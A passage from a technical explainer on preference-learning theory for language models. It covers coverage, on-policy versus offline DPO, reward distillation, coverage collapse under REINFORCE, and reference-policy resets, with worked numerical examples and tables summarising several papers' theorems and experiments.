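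In Kang's online simulation, with β between 1/3 and 1, regret per round fell to almost zero within 100 rounds. The starting policy chose uniformly among six responses, so none was rare.

It is possible to remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the features that responses share. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that a known list of d features determines each response's chance of beating another. Preferences can be intransitive in this model. Greedy sampling then has regret of about

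d⁴ · log² T / (β · C_min)

where C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature space. Frequent responses can then teach the learner about rare ones, but this doesn't help in the two-response example if the good response has a feature that the other lacks. Every comparison that could reveal the value of that feature has to include the good response.

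## How much does on-policy sampling save once good responses appear?

The first few comparisons that include a rare good response can make later ones much easier to get. In the running example, the starting model gives response C 0.1% of the time, and π*_β gives it 58.6% of the time at β = 0.1. Suppose a first batch teaches the model only roughly how good C is but raises C's probability to 10%. The ratio for C falls from 586 to 5.9, and the next 1,000 responses contain about 100 Cs. An offline learner that draws another 1,000 responses from the starting model gets about one C.

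Kim and colleagues call this effect the coverage improvement principle. They prove how many comparisons it can save in a simplified model of DPO.

### Coverage as a function of distance

The simplified model is the one used for the feature coverage coefficient, in which training adjusts only the weights θ on d known features. The starting model's weights are all zero, and π*_β has weights θ* within distance R of zero. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The goal is to bring the learner's weights within ε of θ*, which also keeps the KL divergence between the learner's policy and π*_β below ε².

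The weights must reproduce the rewards divided by β, so R grows as β shrinks. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so if β is 1/R, the rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 2.

Let C(r) be the worst feature coverage of π*_β by any policy whose weights are within r of θ*. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). In the paper's worst case, with distance measured as the sum of absolute differences between weights, C(r) grows like e^r. C alone means C(R), the worst coverage the learner can face at the start. For rewards of a fixed size, R is proportional to 1/β, so C can depend exponentially on 1/β, as the lower bound for online DPO does.

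### The cost of staying offline

The lower bound by Xie and colleagues concerns how long a learner takes to get its first good response. Kim and colleagues study learning after that point and prove a minimax lower bound for offline learning. For every method that uses only pairs from π_ref, the expected error is at least as large as this bound for some target policy.

Their construction has one prompt, one very common response and d rare ones. With R = 7 and d = 10, each rare response has a starting probability of about 0.25%. The target gives all eleven responses nearly equal probability, with small differences that the learner must find. About 95% of the pairs from π_ref contain the common response twice and provide no information. If the sampler were close to the target, only about 9% of pairs would contain identical responses.

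With n pairs, the error in the weights, again as a sum of absolute differences, is at least of order

d · √(C/n)

Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and the factor C applies to all of them because later pairs from π_ref are no more informative than earlier ones.

### One round of on-policy DPO

Each on-policy round fits only its own batch of n pairs. If the learner's weights start the round within r_k of θ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ they end it within r_(k+1), where

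r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k)/n

A = 52 · e^(4βR) · d^(2/p) · log(9βRn/δ) / (λβ²)

The number p, between 1 and 2, determines the distance measure, and λ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under π*_β. The result holds as long as r_(k+1) is at most the smaller of R and 1/(2β).

The proof first shows that fitting the labels by maximum likelihood makes the predicted win probabilities accurate, on average, for pairs from the current policy. Converting those probabilities into reward gaps introduces a factor of e^(4βR), which has the same source as the exponential factor in the χPO bound. For two independent draws, the mean squared error in the gap is twice a variance, so it depends on the weight errors only through the feature covariance of the current policy. Coverage converts this covariance into the covariance under π*_β, with a factor of C(r_k), and λ converts the result into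 a distance between weights.

A smaller r_k gives a smaller C(r_k), which makes the next r_(k+1) smaller still. The table shows this recursion with R = 7, C(r) = e^r and 4,900 pairs per round. It uses β = 1/R and replaces A with R², which drops the constants, the logarithm and the factors for the features.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 3.3 |
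| 2 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

After the second round, coverage is almost perfect and hardly limits learning. From then on, the error depends mainly on label noise and levels off at about 0.105. The guarantee applies only if the batch is larger than C. With only 1,000 pairs per round, the first step would give a bound of 7.3, which is worse than the starting distance, so the guarantee would never take effect.

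The smallest useful batch changes during training. Under the same simplification, a round reduces the bound only if it uses more than about 1,100 pairs at a distance of 7, 90 at a distance of 2 and 5,400 at a distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using more samples early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. If C(r) grows fast enough, shrinking the batches after the first round and finishing with one large batch reduces the total number of samples to roughly that of the first and last batches combined.

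### Comparing total samples

Ignoring constants, logarithms of n and factors for the number of features, the totals are

offline: C/ε²

on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

The table uses R = 7, which makes C about 1,100.

| Target error ε | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 4,400 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 11 million | 490,000 |

The figure of 4,900 doesn't account for the number of rounds. If each of the ln(70) ≈ 4.2 rounds used a batch of 4,900, the total would be about 21,000, still about a fifth of the offline number.

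The "exponential" separation in the paper refers to the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) on-policy. For small ε, both totals grow as 1/ε², so their ratio stays bounded, and on-policy learning saves a factor of C/R², which is about 22 here. It saves nothing when a rough answer (ε = 1) is enough.

The number of pairs both learners need at the start also depends on C, because the first on-policy batch comes from the same π_ref. If R doubles to 14, C rises to about 1.2 million. At ε = 0.1, offline learning then needs about 120 million pairs and on-policy learning about 5.9 million, almost all of them because of the term with C. Coverage improvement speeds up learning after the first informative comparisons, but it doesn't make those comparisons easier to obtain.

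### What the theorem assumes

The formulas describe how sample sizes scale, but they can't be used to estimate the sample size for a real run. For example, the condition in the one-round theorem requires more than a billion pairs per round with ten features, p = 2, βR = 1, C = 1,100 and λ = 0.1, the best possible value of λ.

The most restrictive assumption may be that λ is positive and not too small. The features must vary in every direction under π*_β, but they barely vary under a policy that nearly always gives the same response. In the running example, a feature that marks response C has a variance of 0.24 under π*_β at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05, where the optimal policy gives C 99.6% of the time, the variance is about 0.004. The number of samples in the bound grows as 1/λ, so the guarantee weakens when training changes the model most. The lower bound's construction avoids this problem because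 its target is nearly uniform. The same paper gives a sampler, based on optimal experimental design, that doesn't need this assumption.

The theorem also requires realisability, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces π*_β exactly. Otherwise the bound has an extra error term that more samples don't remove. A linear model with fixed features greatly simplifies a language model, which learns its features during training.

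Bounded rewards limit the factor e^(4βR), which is about 55 when βR = 1 and about 160,000 when βR = 3. The labels must also follow the true preferences. If an annotator systematically prefers longer answers, the same rounds converge just as quickly to that annotator's preferences.

### Learning from scores instead of winners

When a reward model labels the pairs, recording only the winner discards information about how far apart the scores are. Suppose the reward model scores one response 0.2 higher than another. Under Bradley-Terry, the higher-scoring response wins 55% of the time, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 sampled labels, whereas subtracting one score from the other gives the gap directly.

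Reward distillation trains the policy on the difference in scores. Writing r̃ for the reward model's score, one version minimises the average of

( β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) − (r̃(y₁) − r̃(y₂)) )²

Another version, preference distillation, keeps a DPO-style loss but replaces the label for which response won with a probability of winning, like the soft labels in the Phoenix-VL report.

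Kim and colleagues prove that with n sampled pairs, on-policy reward distillation can have an error proportional to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for on-policy DPO. Ten times as many pairs then reduce the error by a factor of ten instead of about three. If the policy class can represent the reward model's scores, the fitted policy matches the score difference on every sampled pair. A policy that would often fail to match new pairs is unlikely to match all n sampled ones, so the chance of a mismatch on a new pair falls as 1/n. DPO learns from random preference labels, so even the correct policy sometimes predicts the loser, and the learner can't rule out wrong policies as quickly.

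This proof allows policy classes that aren't linear and measures coverage by average absolute deviations instead of variances. In the linear case, enough exact score differences determine the weights, so one round is sufficient. The faster rate applies only to learning the reward model's preferences, and training the policy on more pairs doesn't correct errors in the reward model.

### The paper's experiments

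Kim and colleagues first compared on-policy and offline DPO on TL;DR summaries. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs labelled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The on-policy run drew two new responses per prompt in each of five rounds, while the offline run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both used β = 0.1, and GPT-5 mini judged the summaries against the starting model's. On average over five repetitions, on-policy DPO's win rate and reward score rose substantially, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

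The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Offline DPO and preference distillation made three passes over the data, and offline REBEL made five.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
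| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| Calibrated REBEL | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL is a reward distillation method that resets its reference policy every round. Kim and colleagues attribute its decline late in training to these resets. Their calibrated version adjusts the reward to account for what the policy has already learned.

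On-policy training beat offline training for all three methods that have an offline version. On general benchmarks, such as school mathematics and factual knowledge, the on-policy models scored about as well as the starting model or better. But offline DPO beat on-policy DPO on a few of these benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5).

The predicted advantage of learning from scores is less clear. After three rounds, preference distillation scored lower than DPO on the length-adjusted measure and slightly higher on the unadjusted one (44.1% against 43.5%). The chat results also include no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

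These comparisons don't isolate the effect of coverage. The offline DPO runs reused one set of pairs, while the on-policy runs used newly labeled pairs in every round. In total, on-policy DPO trained on three times as many different pairs in the chat experiment and five times as many in the summary experiment, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how well each round's policy covered good responses.

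### Is judging simpler than writing?

The theorem assumes that the annotator's preferences are the true ones. In standard RLHF, the annotator is a reward model, which adds no information beyond the human comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model still helps because judging responses is simpler than generating them.

They argue that learning a reward model first narrows the search. A reward model scores the finished response, and on many tasks a fairly simple function is enough to do this. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its next-word probabilities must reflect how each opening is likely to turn out. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If the first stage finds a simple reward function, the second stage returns a policy that is optimal for it. Together, the two stages search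 only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, while DPO searches among all policies.

The table shows how often summaries from online and offline DPO beat human-written ones in their TL;DR comparison. GPT-4o was the judge, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
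| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO on samples from the resulting model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Improved coverage does not easily explain the fourth row. All of its responses came from the starting model in a single batch, so the sampler never improved. The run still gained about six points over one pass of offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. Other models had written the responses in the human dataset, so the new pairs may have been closer to what the trained model produces.

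Another experiment removed that difference by also drawing the offline pairs from the starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on those pairs reached 56.8%. Online DPO on samples from the starting model, with a reward model choosing the winners, reached 58.8%. Sampling from the offline DPO model and training again reached 65.2%. Changing the sampler seems to matter more here than changing the labeller, as coverage improvement would suggest, although the last run also had a second round of training. In the table, the same change of sampler helped the smaller model but not the larger one.

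Swamy and colleagues then tested two tasks where judging a summary should be no simpler than writing one. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries. Offline DPO scored 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model isn't given. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

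Both results fit their argument, but the two-word test also fits the coverage explanation. Far fewer very short responses are possible, so the starting model probably covers the good ones better. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because the summaries keep their usual length. But the reward model in that test had no way to learn the hidden references, so its labels were poor, and Kim and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee when the labels are wrong.

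Swamy and colleagues also argue that coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remains when both methods use the same regulariser. This objection applies to Song and colleagues' explanation but doesn't address a sampler whose coverage improves from one round to the next.

Both explanations can be right. Coverage affects how quickly a policy learns the reward model's preferences, and how good those preferences are depends on how much simpler it is to judge responses than to generate them.

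### When the models can't represent the answer

A third explanation concerns what each model can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and exact optimisation, so neither sampling error nor the number of labels matters.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
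|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

If both fall short and one class is more expressive than the other, either method can win.

The earlier example of a policy that favours C shows how the second case can arise. π_ref produces A and B about half the time each and C once in a million, only A has a positive reward, and β = 1. Suppose the model can represent only two policies. The first has the correct gap of 1 between A and B but produces C 99% of the time, so its RLHF objective is −13.6. The second almost never produces C but has a gap of 0.9, and its objective is 0.62. With unlimited pairs from π_ref, the average DPO loss is about 0.00002 above the minimum for the first policy and about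 0.0005 above it for the second. DPO therefore selects the first, while RLHF with the correct reward selects the second because its objective is higher.

In this example, drawing pairs from the current policy would expose the mistake, because nearly every response would be a C. But Shi and colleagues construct another case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its loss follow the KL-regularised objective.

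They also give a version of the argument that judging a response is simpler than writing one. Suppose the true reward of a two-token response depends on only k of d features of the first token. A reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce its squared error to about k · log(d)/n. DPO's policy must also predict how the second token will turn out, which depends on π_ref and can involve all d features, so its error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these rates differ by a factor of about 14.

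The smaller error in this result requires an estimator that searches over small sets of features. The proven error for the computationally efficient alternative is √(k · log(d)/n), which is larger than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. The theorem therefore shows no advantage for the efficient method.

In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues restricted either the policy or the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, but worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

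### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test of coverage improvement would change only the sampler. One group of runs would draw every batch from the starting model, and another from the current model. Both would receive the same number of new labels from the same annotator and take the same number of gradient steps. If coverage matters, the second group should do better after the first round, with a larger gap on prompts where good responses are initially rare. The advantage should disappear if batches are too small. On tasks where a program can check answers, researchers could also measure how often each round's model answers correctly.

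Testing the argument about judging requires holding the samples fixed and varying only the labeller, between the original judge and a reward model trained on the judge's earlier comparisons. ROUGE-L would be especially useful because the metric itself can label new summaries correctly. If online DPO still gained nothing with labels from the metric, the case for coverage improvement would look weak. If it gained a lot, the failure in the original test would have come from the reward model's labels.

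More data would help identify mismatched classes. With unlimited data, a gap caused by poor coverage or noisy labels should disappear, as long as π_ref gives every relevant response some probability. A gap caused by a policy that can't represent the optimum should remain until the policy becomes more expressive. Weakening the reward model should eventually reverse that gap.

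## Can training lose the coverage that the starting model had?

Coverage improves from round to round only if training makes the best responses more common, and average reward can rise without that. If a nearly optimal response starts out more common than the best one, training can give the nearly optimal response almost all the probability and make the best response far rarer than it was in the starting model. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can make training exponentially slow even when π_ref often gives the best response.

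The theory is about numerical rewards, and its collapse theorem applies to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds. REINFORCE draws responses from the current policy and changes the parameters in the direction that increases average reward. The theorem assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise, and allows a KL penalty against π_ref of any strength, including none.

### How reward rises while the best response disappears

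The proof uses a single prompt and a tolerance ε of at most 1/64. Training succeeds once the average reward comes within ε of the maximum and stays there.

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Response coverage is 6, so best-of-N sampling would find the best response within a few draws. Each response y has its own score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Without a KL penalty, one step of REINFORCE changes the score by

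α · π(y) · (r(y) − J(π))

where α is the learning rate and J(π) is the average reward. At the start the average is about 0.5, so the scores of both good responses rise. But the near-best response is twice as common, and the factor π(y) makes its score rise about twice as fast. This makes it more common still, and its lead keeps growing. The best response starts to lose probability when its score rises more slowly than the policy's average score.

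The table follows this process for ε = 0.0001 and a very small learning rate.

| Average reward | Best | Near-best | All bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 0.78 | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| 0.906 | 5.8% | 84.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.990 | 0.66% | 98.3% | 0.99% |
| 0.999 | 0.067% | 99.8% | 0.10% |

In the later rows, the best response has about two-thirds of the bad responses' combined probability, b. If we ignore the tiny gap between the two good rewards, b/π(best) − b/π(near-best) stays at its initial value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, because each bad response is so rare that its score hardly moves. As the near-best response gains nearly all the probability, b/π(near-best) goes to zero, so π(best) approaches b/1.5. Further training that makes bad responses less likely therefore makes the best response less likely in the same proportion.

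The small reward gap eventually reverses the decline, but only after the best response's probability has fallen to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)). For ε = 0.0001, this is e^−25, or about 10^−11. Average reward increases at every step during the decline.

By then the policy gives the near-best response almost every time, and its reward is 0.0003 below the maximum, three times the tolerance. To get within the tolerance, training must make the best response more common than the near-best one. But each update to the best response's score contains the factor π(y), the probability that the policy gives that response, so the gradient for that score is below 10^−13. With a learning rate of 0.2, the largest that the theorem allows, training needs at least 57 billion steps to get within the tolerance.

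Exact gradients don't help because the true gradient is this small. An algorithm that estimated the gradient from samples would do worse, since it would need about 10^11 samples to draw the best response once.

### Why a KL penalty to the starting model is not enough

The penalty pulls the policy towards π_ref, which prefers the near-best response two to one. Under the optimal regularised policy, the best response is ½ · exp(3ε/β) times as likely as the near-best one. A policy within ε of the maximum must give the best response at least two-thirds of the time, so this ratio must be at least 2. That requires

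β ≤ 3ε/log 4 ≈ 2.2ε

or about 0.0002 for ε = 0.0001. A stronger penalty would prevent success even with perfect optimisation.

KL(π ‖ π_ref) also barely changes when responses go missing, because it averages over the responses π produces. A policy that always gives the near-best response has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.1. The divergence is almost the same whether the best response has a probability of 0.001 or 10^−11. At β = 0.0002 the penalty is about 0.0002, while the reward has risen by about 0.5 since the start.

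The penalty becomes more favourable to the best response as that response gets rarer. At a probability of 10^−11, it adds about 0.005 to the response's advantage over the near-best one, much more than the reward gap of 0.0003. But the factor π(y) multiplies this advantage too, so the update remains tiny. Without the penalty, the collapse can go further, and the lower bound rises from 57 billion steps to about 10^270.

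These numbers depend heavily on the tolerance. With a KL penalty, the lower bound is about one step at ε = 0.01 and about 680 steps at ε = 0.001. While the policy is stuck, its reward is also only about 3ε below the maximum. The theorem therefore shows that training can stall, but not that ordinary runs stall for long or lose much reward.

### What carries over to preference training

Online DPO keeps π_ref in the ratios inside its loss. Huang and colleagues consider a version for numerical rewards, which applies the squared loss of reward distillation to true rewards and pairs from the current policy. They observe that this loss has the same solution as the objective with a fixed KL reference, and conclude that it is prone to the same collapse. If every gradient step uses new pairs and each response has its own score, the gradient of the loss with the sampling policy held fixed is −4β times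 the REINFORCE gradient for that objective. Gradient descent on the loss therefore follows the same path as REINFORCE, with a rescaled learning rate.

The theorem doesn't cover binary labels, which record only which response won. In the DPO gradient for such labels, the logistic function transforms the reward differences, but the expected change in a response's score still contains the factor π(y), so the scores of rare responses again change slowly. Binary labels also make the example hard because a reward gap of 0.0003 gives the best response only a 50.0075% chance of beating the near-best one. Estimating that chance with a standard error as small as its distance from 50% takes about 44 million comparisons.

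Coverage collapse is consistent with the guarantee that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO, because their algorithm draws a large batch and fully minimises the loss on it before sampling again. In the example, the best response would make up about a sixth of a large first batch from π_ref, and the minimiser does not depend on the optimiser's path. Collapse happens when a learner takes many small steps and each step changes the distribution from which the next samples are drawn.

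### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose to keep the KL penalty strong and move its reference. Their scheme, approximate policy mirror descent, repeats two steps:

1. Set the reference to the latest policy, π_t.
2. Train the next policy to maximise average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The formula for the optimal regularised policy applies to each round, with π_t in place of π_ref. If every round is exact, the policy after round t + 1 is proportional to π_t · exp(r/β). Starting from π_ref, the exponents add up:

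π_t(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

After t rounds, the policy is the optimal regularised policy for a penalty of β/t against the original model. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a method that fine-tunes on reward-weighted samples.

A bound on the remaining error follows from the best response's probability, p_t, or the combined probability of all optimal responses if there are several. The update formula gives

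log(p_(t+1)/p_t) = (r_max − J(π_(t+1)))/β + KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

for one prompt, where r_max is the highest reward. The KL term is never negative, so the shortfall after each round is at most β times the increase in log p. These increases add up to at most log(1/p_0) over all rounds, because no probability exceeds 1. Average reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so the final shortfall is no larger than the average one. Averaging over prompts then gives

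J* − J(π_t) ≤ β · log(C_resp)/t

where J* is the maximum average reward and C_resp is the starting model's response coverage.

The running example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 has a response coverage of 1,000. With exact rounds at β = 1, it changes as follows.

| Rounds | Equivalent β against π_ref | Probability of C | Actual shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.26% | 0.92 | 6.9 |
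| 5 | 0.2 | 6.6% | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 58.6% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.35 |

No response's probability grows by more than a factor of e in a round, so the policy that draws the samples always covers its next target well. If a learner instead used samples from π_ref to target the policy in the last row directly, the single-policy coverage coefficient would be 996.

The early rounds still need enough samples to contain some Cs. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* therefore recommends the method when coverage is weak but not absent.

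### How accurate each round must be

Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that T rounds are enough if the KL divergence of each new policy from its exact target is at most

1/(64 · C_resp · T² · log(eT))

The final shortfall is then at most β · log(2C_resp)/T, nearly the same as with exact rounds. On most prompts, every policy during training also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did.

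This tolerance is very strict. With a response coverage of 1,000, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.1, training needs 77 rounds, each with a divergence of at most 5 × 10^−10. Even then, the theorem guarantees the coverage result for only about 78% of prompts.

The tolerance must be strict because a policy can drop a response of probability p entirely with a KL divergence of only about p. It must therefore be well below the best response's probability. Errors can also accumulate over rounds. In the worst case, a round with divergence D lowers the square root of the best response's probability by √D. To keep the total loss over T rounds small compared with 1/√C_resp, D must be small compared with 1/(C_resp · T²).

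Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if its numbers of samples and gradient steps both grow at most polynomially with the starting model's response coverage, the complexity of the policy class, 1/ε and the logarithm of one over the failure probability. REINFORCE with a fixed reference is not coverage-preserving, because its number of gradient steps grows exponentially in 1/√ε while response coverage stays at 6.

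A simplified form of PPO with reference resets passes the test. In each round it draws a batch of responses from π_t and takes several gradient steps on that batch. Since the policy changes after the batch is drawn, the algorithm weights each response by π(y | x)/π_t(y | x) to correct for the difference. The proof assumes that the policy uses d fixed features and that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. With β = B and failure probability δ, the totals are, up to constants and logarithms,

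gradient steps: C_resp · B³/ε³

samples: C_resp · B³ · (d + log(1/δ))/ε³

Both totals grow with the cube of B/ε because there are about B/ε rounds, and each needs a number of steps proportional to one over the tolerance, or about C_resp · (B/ε)². Halving the target error therefore multiplies both totals by eight.

The strong penalty makes each round tractable by bounding the ratio of target to current probability. In a policy-gradient problem, a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the current policy covers the target well. When coverage is lost, the ratio becomes very large, so the gradient can be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. With β = B, the ratio never exceeds e^4, or about 55, within a round.

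For the collapse example, C_resp · B³ is about 17. At ε = 0.0001, the step bound with resets is therefore about 17 trillion before constants and logarithms, which exceeds the lower bound of 57 billion for a fixed reference. Resets have a proven advantage only at smaller tolerances. At ε = 0.00001, the bound with resets is about 2 × 10^16 steps, while training without them needs at least 5 × 10^34.

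Resets already help at moderate accuracy in a simulation by Huang and colleagues. To make the collapse easier to see, they widened the reward gap to 0.2 and lowered the best response's starting probability to 1/16. Both methods used exact gradients and the same learning rate.

| Reference | β | Steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
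| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

Resets were between 2.5 and 14 times faster, a useful gain but far from an exponential one.

### Clipping and paired responses

Standard PPO also clips the weights π(y | x)/π_t(y | x), so a response gains no further credit once its probability has risen beyond a set factor. In this theory, clipping limits how much a few large weights can distort the estimate from a batch. The number of samples needed then depends on the clipping thresholds rather than the size of the weights. This allows a sample bound for policies without fixed features, provided the policy class contains every round's target and the optimiser solves each round accurately enough. Huang and colleagues don't bound the number of gradient steps in this more general case.

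These proofs use clipping together with the KL penalty. The penalty determines each round's target, and the clipping thresholds are just wide enough to leave that target unclipped. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the weights may range from 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty makes this range narrower. Whether clipping alone can prevent collapse is an open question. It matters in practice because several successful training recipes use clipping without a KL penalty. Many recipes also take only one to four gradient steps per batch, although in theory it is better to solve each round more accurately.

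REBEL, the reward distillation method from the on-policy experiments, uses the same squared loss on pairs from π_t but replaces π_ref with π_t, so it resets its reference without an explicit penalty. When rewards are linear in the features, each round is a convex problem whose exact target has zero loss. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of about C_resp · B³/ε³ on both the number of gradient steps and the number of samples. The number of samples depends only logarithmically on the number of features.

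The Kimi developers used a related loss that takes one response at a time and subtracts the prompt's average reward from that response's reward. This subtraction slightly shifts the target. Correcting for the shift requires a stronger penalty and more rounds, and both bounds worsen to about C_resp^(5/4) · B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2). The sample bound also gains a factor of about d.

REBEL comes closest to preference training, but its guarantee relies on exact reward differences. Replacing these with win-or-loss labels would give a form of DPO that measures its ratios against the latest policy. Direct Nash optimisation, a preference method, already resets its reference this way. REBEL's bounds don't extend to it, because random labels add noise that numerical rewards don't.

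### Should the reference move at all?

Kim and colleagues object to resets because the reward tilt compounds with each round. They start from the same formula, in which K exact rounds of REBEL produce a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β). As K grows, this policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. They regard this as a failure, and for the same reason they advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO.

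A policy's implied preferences also collapse. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Measured against π_ref, the policy implies a preference of 73% after one round, 95% after three and 99.995% after ten.

Huang and colleagues want their algorithm to converge to the highest reward. They measure success without a KL penalty against the starting model, so a policy that always gives the best response is ideal. Kim and colleagues instead want to learn π*_β for a β chosen in advance. This policy preserves some variety and reproduces how strongly people prefer one response to another. Maximising reward makes sense when a proof checker marks answers right or wrong. The case for learning π*_β is stronger when the reward summarises divided human opinion or comes from a reward model that may be wrong.

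If several responses tie exactly for the highest reward, resets keep them in the same proportions as under π_ref, which preserves the variety among correct answers. But a learned reward model rarely gives exact ties. Over 100 rounds at β = 0.1, a meaningless reward difference of 0.01 between two good answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 22,000.

Resets can also reach a fixed target if training stops at the right time. For example, ten exact rounds at β = 1 give the optimal regularised policy for β = 0.1. According to Kim and colleagues, the compounding becomes a problem only when training continues past that point.

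They propose two changes that remove the need to stop on time. One is to keep π_ref in the loss throughout, as online DPO does, although this gives up the protection that resets offer against collapse. The other, reward calibration, keeps the latest policy π_k as the reference but replaces the reward r with

r − c · log(π_k/π_ref)

This subtracts some of the reward that the policy has already absorbed. If c equals β, an exact update gives π*_β however many rounds came before. If c is smaller, the new policy is proportional to

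π_ref^a · π_k^(1−a) · exp(r/β), with a = c/β

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a target of this form, a geometric mixture of the starting model and the latest policy. Repeated exact updates towards this target converge to the optimal regularised policy for a penalty of c. So β controls how far the policy moves in one round, while the policy it eventually converges to depends on c.

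The running example with β = 1 and c = 0.1 shows the difference from plain resets.

| Rounds | Probability of C, plain resets | Probability of C, calibrated resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 16.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 57.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 58.6% |

Calibration slows progress towards C but stops it at the intended target.

The experimental evidence on this disagreement is limited. REBEL's late decline in the chat experiment by Kim and colleagues fits their objection. But they set c to only 0.0003 in the calibrated version, and β was 0.01 in the later rounds, so each of those rounds kept more than 97% of the accumulated tilt. The calibrated version's steadier results are therefore weak evidence that compounding caused the decline.

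*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and using a correspondingly lower β. The formula for exact updates gives both approaches the same final policy. They did reach similar scores on the reward model, but resets achieved a significantly higher true reward. The formula can't explain that difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the path the optimiser takes.

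## Can deliberate exploration find responses the starting model rarely produces?

Resetting the reference policy protects good responses that the model already gives occasionally, but it can't produce one that the model never gives. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to find such a response, but the learner still has to generate it, which can take as many draws as the starting model's poor coverage implies.

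### A bonus for untried responses

Xie and colleagues change online DPO in two places to get exploratory preference optimisation (XPO). In each round, the current policy draws one response, y, and π_ref draws the other, y′. After an annotator labels the pair, the next policy minimises

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α · (sum of log π(y′ | x) over all responses y′ drawn so far from π_ref)

The positive number α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the added term moves probability from the starting model's typical responses to other responses.

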